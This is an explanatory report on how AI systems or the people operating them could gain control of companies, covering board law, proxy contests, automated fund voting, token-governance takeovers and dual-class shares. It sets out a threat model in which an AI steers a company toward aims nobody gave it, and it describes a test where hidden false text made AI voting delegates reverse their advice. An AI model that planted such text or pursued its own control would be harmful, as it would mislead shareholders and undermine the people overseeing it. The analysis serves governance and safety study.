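# How AI systems, or the people who operate them, could gain control of companies

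## What decision rights in a company are and who holds them

A company is an organisation that the law treats as a person in its own right, so it can own property, sign contracts and owe money. The law and the company's founding documents determine who makes its decisions. Decision rights are the recognised powers to make particular decisions for an organisation, such as hiring, spending, or selling the business, and whoever holds the important ones controls the company.

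Companies now use software for much of the work that leads to their decisions, and AI agents for some of it. AI agents are AI systems that take actions towards a goal over many steps, with little human direction. Whether such a system, or the people who direct it, could gain control of a company depends first on who holds control today. Delaware law is a good place to start, because most large American public companies are incorporated there.

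### Selling a factory

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a company's decisions into four steps. For example, a listed pump maker with three factories might consider selling the one that loses money. Someone initiates the decision by drawing up a proposal. Someone ratifies it, choosing which proposals go ahead. Someone implements it, and someone monitors how the people responsible performed and rewards them accordingly.

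The law doesn't limit who may first propose a sale. A plant accountant may get the idea from forecasting software, and the finance chief may turn it into a proposal with a price range and a list of likely buyers. An AI agent could draft the same proposal, and Delaware's rules on boards and officers don't forbid it.

Approval belongs to the board of directors, the small group that shareholders elect to oversee the company. The central text is the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*. Under subsection (a), the business and affairs of every corporation "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding charter) provides otherwise. The phrase "under the direction of" allows directors to leave daily business to officers such as the chief executive. For example, a board might let its chief executive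 sell small assets without asking, but it would normally keep the decision to sell a factory for itself.

Subsection (b) also requires a board to have one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. This rule is the clearest legal obstacle to an AI system taking a board seat. Section 142, which covers officers, has no such requirement, and there are proposals to let AI systems serve as officers.

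A board decision can involve very few humans. Under the default rules, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present can act for the board. On a board of nine, five directors are enough for a meeting, and three of them can approve the sale of a factory. Bylaws can lower the quorum to a third, which here is three directors, and then two votes are enough.

Shareholders ordinarily have no say in the sale of one factory out of three. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 271. Sale, lease or exchange of assets*, they get a vote when the company sells all or substantially all of its assets. The statute doesn't define "substantially all", as the law firm Faegre Drinker notes in a guide, so judges have had to interpret the phrase. In the leading case, *Gimbel v. Signal Companies*, the Delaware Court of Chancery asked whether the assets were "quantitatively vital to the operation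 of the corporation", and whether the sale was out of the ordinary and substantially affected the company's existence and purpose. A 2023 post on the DealLawyers.com blog, *Del. Chancery Addresses “Substantially All” Issue in Asset Deal Challenge*, describes the results as divergent and hard to predict. If the loss-making plant were the only one that made the main product, the company's lawyers might well advise a vote.

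That vote requires a majority of all outstanding voting shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If holders of 70 per cent of the shares vote, more than 71 per cent of those shares must be voted in favour. Even if shareholders approve the sale, the board can still abandon it, subject to the buyer's rights under any contract. Section 271 gives shareholders no power to order a sale that the board does not want.

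Officers then carry out the decision by negotiating and signing agreements. Employees and outside lawyers transfer the land, machines and money, partly through software that executes instructions nobody reads individually.

Whether the sale can be reversed depends almost entirely on timing. The board can change its mind freely until the officers sign a contract. Between signing and completion, it can withdraw only on the terms the contract allows. Once the buyer owns the factory, nobody inside the company can undo the sale alone. Shareholders can dismiss the directors by a majority vote under section 141(k), usually without giving a reason, though they generally need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. Replacing the directors doesn't reverse the sale, however, so the company still has only two factories. A court may still intervene if the company skipped a vote that the law required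 or broke its own charter, since section 144 preserves such claims.

A lender can sometimes bypass this whole chain. If the pump maker has mortgaged its plants and defaults, the lender may be able to sell them without the company's consent, and under section 272 that sale doesn't need a shareholder vote.

### Owners who do not control

The pump maker's shareholders and the people who decide what it does are mostly different people. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, the economist Means (1931) distinguished three things that the owner of a small business combines: having an interest in an enterprise, having power over it, and acting in it. A child who inherits a business, for example, has the interest but almost none of the power, which lies largely with a guardian who has little interest in the business. Means used "control" to mean only the power. In practice,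 he wrote, control lay with whoever could select the board or a majority of it, either by holding the votes or by pressuring those who did. He allowed for an exception, a bank that dictates policy to a company deep in its debt without choosing any directors.

Means used this definition to classify the 200 largest American corporations outside finance at the end of 1929. Managers with no significant shareholding controlled 44 per cent of the corporations, which held 58 per cent of the group's wealth. Individuals or groups who owned half or more of the stock controlled only 11 per cent of the corporations. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held about a third of one per cent. A small shareholder in such a company could ignore the annual election or sign a proxy, which authorises someone else to cast the shareholder's votes. The existing managers appointed the committee that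 received the proxies, so they could in effect pick their own successors.

The figures are rough, because Means had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies and admitted that many classifications were careful guesses. Management control was also never quite secure. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 per cent of the stock of Standard Oil of Indiana, won the votes of 59 per cent of the stock and ousted the chairman, Colonel Stewart.

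Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle developed the argument in their book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Its chapter *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control* shows why the split matters with a calculation. If the people in control own 60 per cent of the shares and make $1 million by selling the company some of their own property at its expense, they bear $600,000 of the loss as shareholders but still come out $400,000 ahead. They would gain even more if they owned a smaller stake. The obstacle is fiduciary duty, a director's or officer's legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. Berle and Means called the law on this point "the only enforceable safeguard which a security owner really has".

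Historians have since questioned how general the separation ever was. Cheffins and Bank (2009) surveyed the dispute in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* and concluded that American ownership had never followed one pattern, but that the separation was still an appropriate reference point. Institutional investors now hold most public company shares, and a few of them acting together could pressure executives in a way that the scattered shareholders of 1929 could not.

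Fama and Jensen argued that investors accept this arrangement because companies divide the four steps of a decision. The people who propose and carry out a decision are, at least in part, different from the people who ratify it and monitor the results. The exception is a small firm where one or two people hold all the detailed knowledge, so it is efficient for them to do all four steps. Those people also own most of the firm, which protects against abuse because they bear most of the losses from their own mistakes.

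If an AI system forecasts the plant's costs, drafts the board paper, handles the sale and then reports on how well it went, the directors still cast the ratifying vote, but most of what they know comes from the system whose proposal they are judging. Knowledge would be as concentrated as it is in a family firm. That concentration is tolerable in a family firm because the people who hold the knowledge also own the firm, whereas the AI system would not own the company.

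### Residual rights, and authority on paper

No contract covers every situation, so someone must have the right to decide whatever contracts and law have not already settled. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call this right residual control and explain ownership as holding it. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book, the book sells unexpectedly well, and the contract has no clause on a second print run. The owner of the printing press then decides whether there will be one. In a corporation, they wrote, the shareholders as a group have residual control and delegate it to the board.

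Lawyers would quibble with that last step, because under section 141(a) the board's power comes from the statute. Shareholders cannot simply instruct the board to sell a factory, but they keep the power to replace the directors.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed the idea to one power, that of excluding other people from an asset. Their example is a yacht with a chef, a skipper who is easy to replace, and a tycoon who is the only customer. At a cost of 100, the chef can learn a cuisine worth 240 to the tycoon and useless anywhere else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both of the others and can expect a third of the 240. That is 80, less than the cost of learning, so the chef does not learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef splits the gain with the tycoon alone, expects 120, and learns. Nobody orders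 the chef to do anything in either case, but ownership of the yacht changes what the chef finds worth doing, so control over things gives the owner some control over people.

A company that rents an AI system owns its factories and records, but the supplier owns the model and can withdraw it. The company is like the customer in Hart and Moore's comparison between employing people and buying in a service. An employer can dismiss one worker and keep the others and the machines, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the supplier altogether.

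Knowing who owns a company doesn't settle who effectively makes the board's decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They built a formal model of how the two can end up with different people. The pump maker's directors have formal authority over the sale. But if they get a ninety-page paper the evening before the meeting and have no figures of their own, much of the real authority belongs to whoever prepared the paper.

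Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argued in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that formal authority exists only at the top, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. In their account, everyone below decides under an informal promise not to be overruled, which the boss has reasons to keep. Similarly, an AI system to which a chief executive has delegated purchasing keeps making decisions only as long as nobody above chooses to overrule it.

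Courts have also had to distinguish formal rights from control in practice. Delaware judges took what the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes as a functional approach. They treated control by someone with less than a majority of the shares as a question of fact, and asked whether that person could exercise "actual control of corporate conduct". Section 144 of the Delaware Code now defines control more strictly for judging deals with a controlling stockholder. The person must have a majority of the votes, a right to have a majority of the board elected, or at least a third of the votes together with enough managerial authority to have the same power as a majority holder. An AI supplier with no shares and no right to name directors falls outside that definition, however heavily the company relies on its system.

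### What it would mean to acquire control

Three tests of control follow: who can choose the decision-makers, which was Means's test; who determines the decisions in practice; and who can undo them. Someone acquires control of a company to the extent that they become the answer to these questions, and has full control when they are the answer to all three.

The people who make a company's decisions are often not the people who can reverse them. A family that holds 60 per cent of the shares but never reads the annual report can choose the directors and, through them, reverse many decisions, while a long-serving chief executive determines nearly everything. Most people would say that the family still has control, since it could act tomorrow. That judgement assumes that the family can use its power in practice, and a power to reverse decisions can easily be unusable. A board that reviews sales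 every quarter has little power over a sale that completes in a week. Similarly, a right to dismiss a system gives a company little power if it cannot operate without that system.

It also matters who would gain the decision rights. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and distinguishes the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to reach them. Under this distinction, an AI system can be either the entity that sets the goals or the system used to reach them.

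The AI system itself would be the entity in control if it steered the pump maker towards an aim of its own that nobody had given it. Most discussion of AI "taking over" is about this possibility. Showing that it has happened takes the most evidence, because a bad recommendation to sell may be only a mistake.

Control by the operator is more familiar. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an AI system and directs its work. It might be the company itself, one ambitious executive, or an outside firm that manages the plants under contract. Here the AI system is a tool, and control moves from some people to others.

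The developer, which trains the model and supplies it to operators, is a separate candidate for holding the decision right. It may never see the pump maker's board papers, but it shapes how the model weighs a closure against a repair, for this customer and every other, and can change that with an update.

Control might also end up with nobody. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, since disruption alone is enough. The directors might defer to the officers and the officers to the software, while the software's operator assumes that the directors are checking. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes a more literal case, in which an automated newsletter collects articles, mails them out, takes payments and pays its bills. It would keep running even if the record of who owns it were lost. Fagan accepts that every corporation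 today still relies on managers' discretion, so this remains a remote prospect for a pump maker, though much less so for a newsletter.

Some argue that control would move to one or more of these holders, though they describe different routes: shareholder votes, special share classes and contracts, the board, a legal form that lets software run a company outright, or the company's dependence on whatever runs its operations. Others argue that shareholders, human directors, fiduciary duties and the courts would keep control with people, because those who hold the legal rights can take back work they have delegated. The two sides disagree about whether legal rights or day-to-day control prevails when they conflict, and about whose aims an AI system with authority would serve.

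## The case that control would pass through shareholder votes

Because shareholders elect the board, anyone who can win enough of their votes can take over a company without its managers' consent. The legal scholar Henry Manne explained the economics of such takeovers in a 1965 article, *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control*. He treated control as valuable in itself and something people compete to acquire. Bad management pushes the share price below what it would be under better managers, and whoever buys enough shares to replace the managers can profit from the difference. If the pump maker trades at $50 a share and a rival believes it would be worth $80 under other directors, the rival can pay shareholders $65 and still expect to profit.

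Manne's argument applies whoever the buyer is. An operator whose AI system finds badly run companies earlier, or wins over voters for less money, should do better than its competitors in the market for corporate control. The case has become stronger since 1965 because many votes now belong to shareholders who don't study how to cast them.

### Buying the votes or winning them

A bidder can buy control through a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares directly from shareholders, usually above the market price. The bidder files its terms with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and must ordinarily keep the offer open for at least 20 business days. It must pay every holder of a given class of shares the same price, and holders who have accepted can withdraw while the offer is open. The company's board has ten business days to give shareholders its view. If enough shareholders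 accept, the bidder pays for the shares and can use the shares' votes to install its own directors.

The board has no vote on the offer, but it may have a poison pill, which makes a large stake ruinously expensive to build. A bidder facing one often tries to replace the directors too, since a new board can remove the pill. Even the threat of a board election can help a bid. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) describes how Paramount Skydance made a rival offer for Warner Brothers Discovery, which already had a deal with Netflix, and threatened to contest the election of Warner's directors. Paramount later raised its offer, Netflix withdrew, and Warner's shareholders approved the Paramount deal in April 2026.

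A proxy contest is a campaign to win enough shareholder votes to replace directors against the board's wishes. A challenger doesn't have to buy a majority of the shares. The challenger first nominates candidates, which most large companies' bylaws require about three or four months before the anniversary of the last annual meeting. The board sets a record date, which under Delaware law falls between 10 and 60 days before the meeting. Whoever holds shares on that date can vote them, even if they sell them the next day.

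Until August 2022, shareholders voting by proxy had to choose between management's whole list of candidates and the challenger's. Axios' *Activists' Pyrrhic victory on proxy voting rules* (2024) explains the universal proxy card that replaced this system. The card lists all the nominees together, so shareholders can pick individuals from either side. The challenger must also solicit holders of at least 67 per cent of the voting power, so it can't campaign only to a few friendly funds.

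Both sides then send letters, issue press releases and meet large investors. Most people hold shares through a broker or bank, which passes on the materials and collects voting instructions. A later proxy card cancels an earlier one, so campaigning can continue until the meeting. Inspectors check and count the proxies. In a contested election the candidates with the most votes normally win, so if nine seats are open, the top nine candidates take them.

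Few contests for board seats reach a shareholder vote. Crozier and colleagues, who work for a firm that solicits proxies, found only one that had by June 1, 2026, among American companies worth $250 million or more. It was at Ingles Markets, where the challenger won the single seat it sought. Six other contests ended in settlements, five of which gave the challenger at least one seat. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Saffari, 2026) covers a broader set of 98 campaigns, six of which reached a vote. Challengers gained 58 seats in all, 57 of them by settlement. Governance Intelligence (2026) reported figures from the data firm Diligent showing that 84 of the 85 seats gained in the first half of the year came from settlements. In all three sources, boards conceded seats before shareholders could vote on them.

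Sometimes a public demand is enough to change a board. Norwegian Cruise Line added five directors after the hedge fund Elliott publicly called for change, according to Crozier and colleagues. Small shareholders can also stop a sale. In 2025 Two Seas Capital, which held 6.2 per cent of Core Scientific, campaigned against CoreWeave's acquisition of the company, and the shareholders voted the deal down.

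Most of these victories, however, fall well short of control by Means's test, which requires a majority of the board. Saffari judges that the universal card has made it easier to win a single seat but "nearly impossible" to win a majority at the ballot. An operator that wanted control of the pump maker would probably have to make a tender offer or keep winning seats over several years.

### How far a bloc of votes goes

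Suppose that the pump maker has 100 million shares with one vote each (some companies give certain shares more), and a challenger owns 8 million of them. Its candidate is competing with one of the board's for a single seat. If 70 million shares are voted, including the challenger's, its candidate needs more than 35 million votes. Over 27 million of those must come from the other 62 million shares voted, or just over 43.5 per cent of them. Low turnout helps the challenger because its 8 per cent stake supplies 11.4 per cent of the votes cast.

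Now suppose 15 million of those 62 million shares belong to funds that all follow one automated voting policy. If the policy backs the challenger, the challenger needs 12 million of the remaining 47 million votes, or 25.5 per cent. If it backs the board, the challenger needs 27 million of them, or 57.4 per cent. Whoever writes the policy therefore decides which of these thresholds the challenger must meet, and can do so without owning any shares.

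### Votes without ownership

A bloc of 15 per cent is realistic, because the three largest managers of index funds (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) together hold more than that at many large American companies. An index fund buys and holds the shares in a market index. Its investors take the gains and losses, but the manager usually casts the votes.

The owner of a diversified portfolio has little reason to study the questions put to shareholders. *The AI Will Vote the Shares* (Levine 2026) points out that such an owner gets hundreds of them a year, and that almost none of the answers affects the owner's wealth. In 2026 each of the three asset managers divided its voting staff into two teams with separate policies. This splits each manager's votes on paper, but Crozier and colleagues report that the two teams still often vote the same way. The managers have also offered investors a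 say over their share of the votes, but most either ignore the offer or choose the manager's own policy.

Proxy advisers sell help with this workload by researching what is on companies' ballots and recommending how to vote. Two of them, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have over 90 per cent of the market, according to Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, an article by a political scientist. The article also cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation might move a result by 20 percentage points. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, the SEC official Daly (2026) complained that such firms can influence management "without having to buy a single share of stock". Daly added that many fund managers make the recommendation their default, and overriding a default takes effort. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the fund manager has formal authority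 over the vote, but the adviser often has much of the real authority.

Hedging and borrowing can separate votes from ownership more completely. Henry Hu and Bernard Black named the practice "empty voting" in a 2006 article, *The New Vote Buying*. An empty voter has more votes than its economic interest in the company would justify, and may gain when the company does badly. One example is Perry Capital, a hedge fund that owned shares in King Pharmaceuticals when the drug company Mylan agreed in 2004 to buy King at a high price. Perry bought 9.9 per cent of Mylan and hedged away the risk of those shares. It could then vote for the purchase and would profit on its King shares even if Mylan overpaid.

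The record date also makes it worthwhile to borrow shares. In 2002 the fund Laxey Partners held about 1 per cent of British Land, a property company, but voted about 9 per cent at the company's annual meeting because it had borrowed the rest shortly before. If a challenger at the pump maker borrowed 5 million shares over the record date from holders who would otherwise have voted, it would have 13 million votes and need 38.6 per cent of the remaining votes instead of 43.5 per cent. Disclosure rules may reveal such a position. The lender can also recall its shares to vote them, but an investor who lends shares for a fee may not be following the contest.

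### From proxy advisers to in-house AI

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using proxy advisers for its American votes, according to an internal memo reported in Reuters' *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). It replaced them with an internal AI system called Proxy IQ. The system manages the voting, analyses data for more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers, according to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026). *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) puts the arm's client assets at more than $7 trillion, though that figure covers bonds and cash as well as voting shares. Wells Fargo has also stopped relying on outside recommendations and votes through a customised system from the technology company Broadridge.

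JPMorgan's portfolio managers can presumably still disagree with Proxy IQ, so people keep the formal authority. Their real authority depends on how often they judge for themselves instead of just following the recommendation, and they had the same choice when the recommendation came from ISS.

Other managers have respectable reasons to follow. Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Proxy Advisor*, trained machine-learning models on past proposals and found that votes in line with the models' advice were associated with higher share returns and better long-term performance. The proxy advisers' recommendations didn't improve on the models. Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, gave an AI system ISS's guidelines and found that it agreed with ISS on 75 per cent of shareholder proposals. Disagreement was more common at companies that disclosed hiring a governance consultant, which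 Lee and Souther read as a sign that companies can influence ISS. Daly also recommended that investment firms use AI agents to review hundreds of ballots at almost no cost, provided that someone checks the output.

The advisers are moving away from the single recommendation that made them powerful. Glass Lewis will end its standard voting policy in 2027 and move clients to custom policies or a choice of perspectives. ISS now sells a research product with no recommendation attached. Crozier and colleagues attribute much of this to legal and political pressure. The advisers won a victory in July 2025, when a federal appeals court held that voting recommendations aren't "solicitations" under the proxy rules. But that December a presidential order directed the SEC to examine the advisers again, the Federal Trade Commission opened competition investigations, and Florida and Texas sued. In August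 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter that had promised ISS no antitrust action (Law360, *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*).

Regulators have also made it easier for funds not to vote. In December 2026 the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirmed that a manager and a client with a passive strategy may agree that the manager will abstain or not vote. The guidance cites an estimate that about 3 per cent of meetings would lack a quorum if index funds did not take part. SEC chair Paul Atkins said the next day that investment firms remain responsible for their votes even when they use a proxy adviser, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026).

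The automated bloc would affect the pump maker's contest far less by abstaining than by taking a side. If its 15 million shares don't vote, 55 million remain, and the challenger needs more than 19.5 million of the other 47 million. That is 41.5 per cent, only slightly below the original 43.5 per cent.

### Errors, shared models and altered inputs

Bad advice from an AI system does limited harm if it affects one vote, but many shareholders might get the same bad advice at once. Estin, Capuano and Fallati (2026), in *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity how to vote in contested elections from 2023 to 2025. Their combined recommendations favoured the challenger in 45 per cent of cases, management in 37 per cent and a mixture in 18 per cent. ISS and Glass Lewis each supported management in more than half of the contests over the same years. Challengers won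 at least one seat in 41 per cent of the elections studied.

A consistent bias like that would matter if it persisted in the systems institutions use. Estin and colleagues expect even custom voting systems to run on a few major models, so separate funds could share a bias without coordinating. An update by one developer could then change votes at thousands of companies.

But when the researchers in the same study repeated identical queries, a single chatbot changed its vote at least once in 38 per cent of the contests. This is a reason to doubt that chatbots would produce a solid bloc. A thousand small investors who asked the same chatbot separately might well get conflicting answers and partly cancel out each other's votes. An asset manager, however, can apply one answer to all its shares.

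The study has weaknesses as evidence about institutional investors. It comes from Kekst CNC, a communications firm with an interest in selling advice on such contests. The elections were already over, so the chatbots may have had access to the results. Ervine (2026) adds that nobody gave the chatbots a voting policy, so their answers probably resemble those a small investor would get.

Mistakes can also start with a company's public record. Sadowsky (2026), in *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*, describes a hypothetical system that confuses a board's chair with a disgraced executive of the same name, then takes in an unfounded blog post days before the meeting. The company sees only the result, whereas with a human analyst it would at least have someone to call.

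Free Systems tested whether AI voting advice could be deliberately manipulated. Its author gave an AI delegate his own views on corporate governance and asked it about a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks. It advised voting no, as he would have done. He then added text, invisible to human readers, which falsely claimed that large investors and proxy advisers supported the proposal, and the delegate changed its advice. A second system, instructed to follow ISS's principles, matched ISS on more than 90 per cent of 35 proposals and was harder to manipulate, but he still reversed its advice on a Disney proposal by adding a section about how investors supposedly viewed such requests.

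One person ran these tests, on models that newer ones have since surpassed, and Free Systems acknowledges that recent models often detect hidden text. Shareholder proposals of this kind are also usually advisory, so changing one vote wouldn't transfer control. But in a contested election, too, the people seeking votes write much of what the voting system reads.

They don't need hidden text to take advantage of that. Estin and colleagues found that press releases made up nearly a third of the chatbots' citations, while the long slide presentations that campaigns prepare for proxy advisers were rarely cited. They suggest testing whether campaigns should issue more releases to "flood the zone". An AI system could write them at almost no cost. American law prohibits materially false statements in proxy campaigns, but it doesn't prohibit campaigns from repeating themselves.

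The chatbots' most common reason for backing management was that ISS or Glass Lewis backed it. If the advisers stop publishing standard recommendations, AI systems will lose an outside judgement they now rely on, and the campaigns' own material may influence them more.

### Takeovers by token

Some blockchain organisations have already lost control to people who bought or borrowed votes. These organisations keep their rules in software on a shared digital ledger. Holders of their tokens vote on proposals, and the software often carries out the result automatically.

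Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency, lost $182 million this way on April 17, 2022. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), an attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to obtain roughly 80 per cent of the votes, approved a proposal that sent Beanstalk's funds to the attacker, and repaid the loan. The borrowing, the vote and the repayment took place in a single transaction. This was a nearly pure case of empty voting, because the attacker had no lasting stake in Beanstalk.

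The takeover of Steem, a blockchain for social media, took longer. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun acquired 30 per cent of its tokens, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of such attacks. Token holders elected 20 "witnesses" who ran the network, and the sitting witnesses froze Sun's tokens. Sun won the struggle that followed over who would fill the 20 places. Several cryptocurrency exchanges helped him by voting with their customers' tokens, much as a fund manager votes with its investors' shares.

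Low turnout makes these takeovers cheaper because an attacker can win with fewer tokens. At Yuan Finance in 2021, an attacker needed only 4 per cent of the tokens to pass a proposal that gave them control. Votes are also concentrated. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated in 2022 that under 1 per cent of holders had 90 per cent of the voting power at several large blockchain organisations.

In July 2024 a disputed proposal at Compound, a lending service, passed by about 682,000 votes to 634,000. Those votes represented only about 13 per cent of Compound's 10 million tokens. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) traces the winning side to 29 accounts that had bought tokens over the previous four months. About 82 per cent of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, too late for opponents to respond.

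A listed company is harder to take over in this way. Voting rights are fixed on a record date well before the meeting, so a loan lasting seconds on the day of the vote would be useless. A winning vote puts directors on the board but doesn't move any money by itself. Those directors owe fiduciary duties, and a court can restrain them. Beanstalk and Compound both moved towards this model afterwards, Beanstalk by requiring human approvals and Compound by appointing someone who can veto proposals.

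An AI agent can cast token votes directly, because it can hold the cryptographic keys to a blockchain account. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, included voting among the activities of such agents and found no unified treatment of the security problems this creates. Company shares, by contrast, need a legally recognised owner, so an AI system can vote them only through a person or an organisation.

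### What takes money

An AI system could do much of a challenger's work at the pump maker without owning anything. It could compare the company's costs with its competitors', draft the case for new directors and answer shareholders' questions. Activist investors increasingly use AI to find targets, according to Law360's *Activists Shift Focus To M&A, AI In Quieter Proxy Season* (2026). A system could also influence the election on the voters' side, by making the recommendation a fund adopts or by casting the fund's votes.

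Better analysis may help an operator raise capital, but the operator still needs that capital to buy shares. At $50 each, the challenger's 8 million shares cost $400 million. To reach a majority through a tender offer at $65, it would have to buy just over 42 million more for about $2.7 billion, including $630 million above the market price.

A proxy contest is far cheaper, but someone still has to own shares to nominate candidates, and pay for lawyers and for contacting holders of two-thirds of the votes. Directing the 15 million votes in the automated bloc requires no capital, only the consent of the fund managers, who can withdraw it before the next meeting if they notice that the system has been voting for someone else's benefit.

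## The case that control would pass through special share classes and contracts

Shareholder votes won for one meeting can be lost at the next, so control lasts longer when it rests on rights in a company's charter or contracts that no later vote can undo. The holder can use these rights without persuading thousands of shareholders, and anyone else who wants them used, including an AI system or its operator, has to persuade only the holder.

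The most familiar source of these rights is dual-class shares, where one class of shares carries more votes per share than another. Ordinary shareholders can't remove this difference on their own, because section 242 of the Delaware Code requires the board to propose a change to the charter before holders of a majority of the votes can approve it. If the change would damage one class's special rights, that class must also approve it separately. A founder who holds most of the high-vote shares can therefore block the change in both votes.

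### How little stock a majority takes

Suppose that a fraction f of a company's shares carry k votes each and the rest carry one. The high-vote shares have a majority of the votes when kf > 1 − f, or f > 1/(k + 1). A founder who holds all the high-vote shares therefore needs just over 1/11 of the equity (9.1 per cent) if they carry ten votes each, and just over 1/21 (4.8 per cent) if they carry twenty.

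If the pump maker had ten-vote founder shares, a founder could control it with about 9.1 million of its 100 million shares. At $50 each, those shares would be worth about $455 million. If every share had one vote, a majority would be worth more than $2.5 billion.

Such a small stake gives the founder less reason to treat the company well. In Berle and Means's example, owners of 60 per cent of a company made a net gain of $400,000 by taking $1 million from it. With 9.1 per cent, they would gain about $909,000, and with 4.8 per cent about $952,000.

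Issuing new voting shares can weaken this kind of control. A founder with 10 million ten-vote shares has 100 million of the pump maker's 190 million votes, or 52.6 per cent. If the company then sells 15 million new one-vote shares, the founder's portion falls to 48.8 per cent. Some companies avoid this problem by selling non-voting shares to the public.

Even a well-funded operator would find it hard to buy high-vote shares in a listed company. American stock exchanges restrict listed companies from reducing the votes of their existing shareholders, so companies usually create high-vote shares before they list. Founders' high-vote shares also commonly turn into one-vote shares when the founder sells them to an outsider. However, an operator that starts its own company can give itself high-vote shares from the start.

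Many founders now use special share classes to keep control of their companies. In the United States, 41 per cent of the companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

### Whether the company suffers

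Manne's market for corporate control doesn't work on a company whose founder holds a majority of the votes. A low share price may attract bidders, but the founder can refuse them all. A bad controller could therefore do damage for decades.

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made this case in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accepted that a founder might be the best person to run a company when it goes public, but over time the founder ages, the business changes, and an heir with no particular talent may take over. Founders also tend to sell shares, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes.

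Bebchuk and Kastiel added that founders have little reason to give up the structure even when it has become harmful. Suppose the pump maker is worth $5 billion and would be worth $500 million more with equal votes. A founder with 9.1 per cent of the equity would gain about $45 million from the change but lose control, and would refuse it if control was worth more than that to them. Bebchuk and Kastiel wanted special voting rights to expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders chose to extend them.

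Founders reply that control protects projects that take years to pay off. Larry Page and Sergey Brin made this argument in their letter to investors before Google went public in 2004, and warned that buyers would have little influence over strategy. The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani developed a version of it in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). A founder may see value in a plan but be unable to prove it yet to investors, who might fire the founder before the plan succeeds. Investors who dislike the bargain can pay less for the shares or buy something else.

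Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points. This is limited evidence in the founders' favour. The most promising companies can most easily persuade investors to accept shares with weak voting rights, so the share structure may not have caused the difference. Three years is also too short to test an argument about ageing founders.

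Studies covering longer periods are less favorable to dual-class shares. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), found that dual-class companies were worth more than similar single-class companies when they went public, but that the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported in 2018 that seven or more years after going public, companies with permanent special votes traded at a discount to those whose special votes had an end date. Both results fit Bebchuk and Kastiel's account, though neither shows that every founder becomes a liability.

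### Control by contract

A company can also give someone control over particular decisions by contract. Shareholder agreements often give an investor the right to nominate directors, or to veto decisions such as new borrowing, a merger or the choice of chief executive. For example, a software supplier might pay $100 million for 2 per cent of the pump maker on condition that the company sells no factory without its consent. Even if shareholders then replaced all nine directors, the new board would still need the supplier's consent to sell a factory. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the contract removes one decision from the owners' residual control.

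Private technology companies use both kinds of right. Before the AI developer Anthropic went public, its preferred investors elected one of its directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), earlier versions of the company's charter required either that director or 61 per cent of the board to approve matters listed in an unpublished agreement.

Suppliers and lenders can also negotiate rights. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, describes other supplier contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. He cautions that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

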